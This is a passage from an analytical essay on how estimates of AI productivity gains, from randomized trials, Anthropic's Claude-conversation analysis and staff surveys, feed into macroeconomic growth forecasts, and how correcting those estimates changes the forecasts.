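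A staff speedup of 4 then makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and a speedup of 1.55 makes it about 1.2 times as fast. The exponent is a guess. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so the fourfold speedup would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, and the top of that range is above Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic estimated that staff productivity would have to rise about ten times further to double the pace of progress. By Redwood Research's formula, a total staff speedup of about 5.3 times would be enough. The two estimates differ widely on how close the threshold is, and Anthropic could help resolve the disagreement by publishing its survey question and the model it used to convert productivity into pace of progress.

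Staff estimates are still useful, because employees may be the only people with months of experience with an unreleased model. But these estimates need to be checked against measured work. *Section 2* reports that some early claims of large gains from AI at Anthropic did not hold up when the company investigated them. To check the estimates, a company could randomly give some teams a new model a few weeks before others and compare the experiments they complete. Staff would not have to work without AI, although the result would show only what the new model added.

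These checks are now more urgent. In September 2026, Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling due to AI. The following month, METR's outside assessment estimated that the overall increase was close to a doubling, but its range was too wide to establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

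## Using trial estimates in economic forecasts

Economists turn trial results into growth forecasts by multiplying them by other numbers, such as the share of work that AI could affect. Correcting a trial's estimate changes the forecast proportionally, but the other numbers are often less certain than that estimate.

### The standard formula

Several forecasts use a formula from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It is a version of Hulten's theorem, an economic result about how savings in one part of the economy add up:

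productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. If AI affects tasks worth 10% of GDP and makes them 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 2%.

Each of the two terms is a product of two numbers. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) lists the values in the 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper.

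| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could help with ("exposed" tasks) | 19.9% |
| Share of exposed tasks where using AI would be profitable | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed tasks | 57% |

AI therefore affects 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of GDP, and saves 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%, of the cost of those tasks. Multiplying the two percentages gives a TFP gain of 0.70% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

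The 57% is labour's share of the cost of tasks exposed to AI. The formula includes it because AI saves labour, and part of the cost of any task goes on equipment and buildings. Coupé and Wu instead call it the share of jobs exposed to AI, which makes the 15.4% look like a saving across the whole economy, more than 20 times the actual forecast. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same formula, and Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, labels this term "Labor's share of income from exposed tasks".

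The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in only that share of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that the share may be different for language models and should rise as computing gets cheaper.

### The two studies behind the 27%

Acemoglu estimated the saving in labour costs by averaging the results of two studies. In one, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and earned bonuses for quality. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which they could use on the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated program, so both groups had a similar interruption.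 Experienced professionals in the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

The control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (about 40%) less. Grades rose by 18%, or 0.45 SD. Both results were significant at p < 0.001, so selection for significant results can have exaggerated them only slightly. They may even understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because only 80% of the ChatGPT group used it and 10% to 20% of the control group did too.

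It is less clear that the saving applies to ordinary jobs. The trial's tasks came with short, complete instructions and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, which would be risky where mistakes matter. Noy and Zhang expect somewhat smaller effects in the real economy.

The other study took place in a real workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as a large software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour (14% in an earlier version of the paper).

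Less skilled and less experienced agents became about 30% more productive. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most experienced agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly, so a company with mostly experienced staff should expect less than the average gain of 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their results come from a single firm and do not show the effect on total employment or wages.

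Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 40% saving in time and a 14% gain in output. Mixing the two measures hardly matters here, because converting both to time savings gives an average of 26%, though converting both to gains in output per hour would give 40%.

The choice of studies matters more. Using only the customer-support result would cut the forecast roughly in half, to 0.37% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel point out that the agents' gain began at 14% and rose to about 25% within a few months. Using only the 25% figure would give a forecast of 0.65%.

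### Correcting the saving and changing the share of tasks

Coupé and Wu's averages of 17% and 7.4% cover far more kinds of work than the two studies behind the 27%. The two averages differ in how they correct for missing studies. The next table puts all three figures into the formula, with labour's share fixed at 57%. The rows use the shares of GDP implied by three of the forecasts.

| Share of GDP affected | TFP gain with 27% saving | With 17% | With 7.4% |
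|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.70% | 0.44% | 0.19% |
| 9.2% (Arnon, before later growth) | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 30% (Aghion and Bunel) | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

All the figures are totals over ten years. Replacing 27% with 17% cuts each forecast by 37%, and replacing it with 7.4% cuts it by 73%. Coupé and Wu's figures are gains in output, and converting them to savings would lower the forecasts slightly further.

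A 10% error in the saving changes the forecast as much as a 10% error in the share of tasks, but the share is much more uncertain. Aghion and Bunel consider cases where 18.5% to 68% of tasks are exposed to AI and where AI is profitable for 23% to 80% of those. The share of GDP affected could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 54%, a 13-fold range. The savings discussed so far range from 7.4% to 40%, about fivefold. Even with the lowest saving, the bottom row of the table gives a higher forecast than Acemoglu's.

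The share of tasks affected and the average saving per task are also related. Counting more tasks as affected usually means adding tasks that AI helps with less, which should lower the average saving. A forecast that combines the widest definition of affected tasks with the saving from a task chosen to suit AI will therefore overstate the gain.

### Why other forecasts are higher

According to Haskel and Corrado, forecasts of how much AI will add to annual labour productivity growth over the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, tends to rise by more than TFP because companies also invest in more equipment. Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP growth therefore become about 0.12 points of labour productivity growth.

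Aghion and Bunel's central forecast is almost ten times Acemoglu's, although they use the same formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year

About half of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the larger share of exposed tasks. Another third comes from assuming that AI will be profitable for half of those tasks because computing costs fall by about 22% a year. The higher saving accounts for only about a sixth. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to the share of GDP.

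Their 40% saving is the average of three results, including the original 55.8% from the Copilot trial. Acemoglu left that trial out because its task was narrow. Replacing the 55.8% with the corrected figure of about 36% lowers the average saving to about 34% and the forecast to 0.58 percentage points a year. That is still eight times Acemoglu's forecast.

Arnon puts the share of exposed tasks at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, though both use the same ratings. The ratings sort tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and researchers later gave the groups scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle group contains tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took its score of 0.5 to mean exactly 50% and left the group out. This difference in interpretation changes the forecast more than replacing a 27% saving with 17% does.

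Arnon starts with a 25% cost saving that grows to 40% over the coming decades, and adds a curve for how quickly companies adopt AI. Arnon projects that TFP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The 25% is only a rough average, because some of the studies behind it measured outcomes other than cost savings, such as job applicants' chances of being hired. Arnon also lists the Copilot result as a 56% increase in speed, when it was a 56% reduction in time.

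*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, averages the three most precise trial estimates to get a gain of 30%. Choosing precise trials limits exaggeration by chance, but it does not make the tasks more typical. The paper forecasts an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services are a smaller part of the economy.

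Filippucci and colleagues do not multiply the gain by labour's share (57%). They argue that a worker who finishes sooner also uses a computer and an office for less time, so AI saves on equipment as well as wages. That is reasonable if the company can use the equipment for something else, but not if it sits idle. Omitting labour's share raises a forecast by three quarters, which more than offsets correcting the gain from 27% to 17%.

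### Anthropic's estimates from Claude conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic published a forecast based on users' conversations with its model Claude rather than on trials. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by wages, and assumed that AI saved no time on tasks absent from the conversations. It forecast that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if the whole economy adopted current models over ten years.

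The 80% estimate was made without a control group. In Anthropic's test on 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude is therefore fairly good at ranking tasks by length, but a correlation does not show that the average is right, and Claude tended to overestimate. The conversations also leave out the time people spend checking and correcting the work afterwards, and people are more likely to bring Claude the tasks it does well.

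The time saving is the more important input in this forecast. Anthropic measures gains in logarithms, so an 80% saving counts as ln 5, or 1.61. A total gain of about 18% over ten years then implies that AI speeds up tasks worth roughly 11% of wages, close to Arnon's share of GDP. Replacing the 80% saving with Coupé and Wu's 17% gain in output would cut the forecast from 1.8 points a year to about 0.18. The forecast therefore depends heavily on Claude's estimates, although current tools probably produce a gain larger than 17%, because the trials behind that figure mostly tested older and weaker models.

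Anthropic revised the forecast in January 2026 by multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate on that task. This lowered the forecast to 1.2 percentage points a year for conversations in the Claude app and to 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

Even this correction may be too small, because it assumes failed attempts take no time. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour task to 12 minutes but fails a third of the time, and the worker then has to do the task by hand. The average time is 12 + 20 = 32 minutes, a saving of 47%. Anthropic's method would count a saving of 66%. If every task were like this, the forecast would fall to about 0.7 points. Anthropic argues that workers may use AI only for the parts of a task where it succeeds, in which case failures would waste less time.

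Anthropic also allowed for bottlenecks, which are necessary tasks that AI does not speed up. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach the class. Suppose a job takes eight hours, and AI cuts the time for four hours of that work by 80%. The same work then takes 4.8 hours, so the worker can do 1.67 times as much. The standard formula gives 2.24 times as much because it assumes that workers can partly replace the slow tasks with fast ones. When Anthropic assumed that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the forecast fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 after adjusting for success. Without that adjustment, the forecast rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points when Anthropic assumed easy substitution.

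The January report also says that a sample of a million conversations replicated the original 1.8 points, but this is not independent confirmation. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations because that cut-off reproduced the earlier result. Lowering the cut-off to 15 would have raised the forecast to about 5 points.

The table converts all the forecasts to labour productivity, dividing TFP gains by 0.6 where necessary.

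| Forecast | Gain on affected tasks | Extra labour productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 27% | 0.12 |
| Arnon, to 2035 | 25% at first | 0.25 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 40% | 1.1 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and Britain | 30% | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 80% less time | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, adjusted for success | lower, varies by task | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic, also with bottlenecks | lower, varies by task | 0.6 to 0.8 |

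### From saved time to output

Observed effects on pay and working hours have been much smaller than the trials might suggest. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time. The records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and the average effect was very unlikely to exceed 1%.

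AI could still have raised output despite this result, because workers can produce more in the same hours without a rise in pay, at least for a while. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before companies had today's agents, though the savings in the International Labour Organization's 2026 review were similarly small.

Small time savings can still add up to a larger gain than the lowest forecasts. According to a survey that Arnon cites, 26.4% of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. If each saved 3% of their hours and used all of that time to produce more, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 0.8%. That corresponds to a TFP gain of nearly 0.5%, about two thirds of what Acemoglu forecast for a decade. Yet in Arnon's model, AI adds only 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025. Either workers overestimate the time they save, or most of that time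 does not become extra output.

Saved time may go unused partly because of the way people work. Customer-support agents who finish a chat sooner can start the next one in the queue. But a salaried employee who writes a report in half the time may have nothing else to do that day, or may spend the saved time improving the report. Participants in Noy and Zhang's trial earned bonuses for quality and could leave when they finished, so they had a stronger reason to save time than many employees do.

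Saving one person time can also create work for someone else, as with the longer code reviews that Chen and Stratton found. A forecast that applies the coding gain to all of software development leaves out this extra work.

Arnon found that job growth since 2021 has stalled in the occupations most open to automation. Where AI could do the entire job, employment was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021, though these jobs are only about 1% of the total. This is weak evidence about productivity because other changes, such as a fall in hiring after the pandemic, may have affected the same occupations. Employment could also stay the same while each worker produced more.

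National productivity statistics can't yet show which forecast is right. Arnon expects AI to add only 0.09 points to TFP growth in 2027 and about 0.2 at the peak in the early 2030s, which is less than growth normally varies from year to year. Anthropic's figure of 1.8 points would be much easier to see if sustained, since it would double the average growth in American labour productivity since 2019. But it is an average over ten years of adoption, so slow growth in the first few years would not rule it out.

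### Agents, research and the pace of adoption

All the corrections so far concern people working with AI, so they could make a forecast less accurate if most of the future gain comes from agents that replace whole tasks. A trial of a 2023 chatbot might correctly find a 17% gain, but an agent that does the same work for a tenth of the labour cost saves 90%. With that saving and Aghion and Bunel's 30% share of GDP, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 15% over ten years, or 1.5 points a year. This figure is rough because the formula is an approximation for small changes.

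Trials can also miss the benefit of future improvements. Jones and Tonetti argue that automation's main benefit comes from moving tasks from people, whose productivity improves slowly, to machines that improve quickly. In their model, a company switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so a trial at that point would find no saving. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. At 3 points a year, the machine would do the task for about 26% less than a worker after ten years and 45% less after twenty.

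Faster research could matter even more, because new ideas can raise productivity across the whole economy. If TFP normally grows by 0.8% a year and AI raised that rate by a tenth, the extra 0.08 points would exceed Acemoglu's entire forecast. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* therefore objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's overall economic effect but leaves out its most important channels. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate, so they say their 0.68 may be a lower bound.

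With Toner-Rodgers's paper discredited, forecasters have little trial evidence on how AI affects research. METR's October 2026 assessment suggests that AI has substantially accelerated progress at Anthropic, but that is only one company, and it works on software, which it can test quickly. New materials and drugs still need physical experiments. The lack of good trials is a reason to treat faster research as a separate scenario with a wide range, rather than set its effect to zero.

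Those who expect slower growth reply that its pace depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and reorganise around it, however capable the models are. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity noticeably. Aghion and Bunel explain that early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a single turning shaft. The large gains came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. Companies may similarly have to change who approves work, who is responsible for mistakes and how staff share information before agents can do much of the work.

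Past technologies give some idea of how fast AI is likely to spread. Arnon finds that 40% to 50% of workers typically use a major new technology by the end of its first decade, and that generative AI has spread somewhat faster so far. Companies take longer to build a technology into their main operations. Filippucci and colleagues expect 30% to 60% of firms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany to use AI in core business functions by 2034.

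This history is good evidence against assuming that a more capable model raises output as soon as it is available. It is weaker evidence about AI companies' own research, where staff build the tools and can use them immediately. New firms can also organise around agents from the start, without waiting for older companies to change.

Slow adoption also delays the gain without reducing its eventual size. If agents would raise TFP by 20% once every company used them well, and only 30% of that gain arrived in the first decade, TFP would still be 6% higher after ten years. That is more than eight times Acemoglu's forecast. Correcting the 27% saving would not have revealed this possibility.
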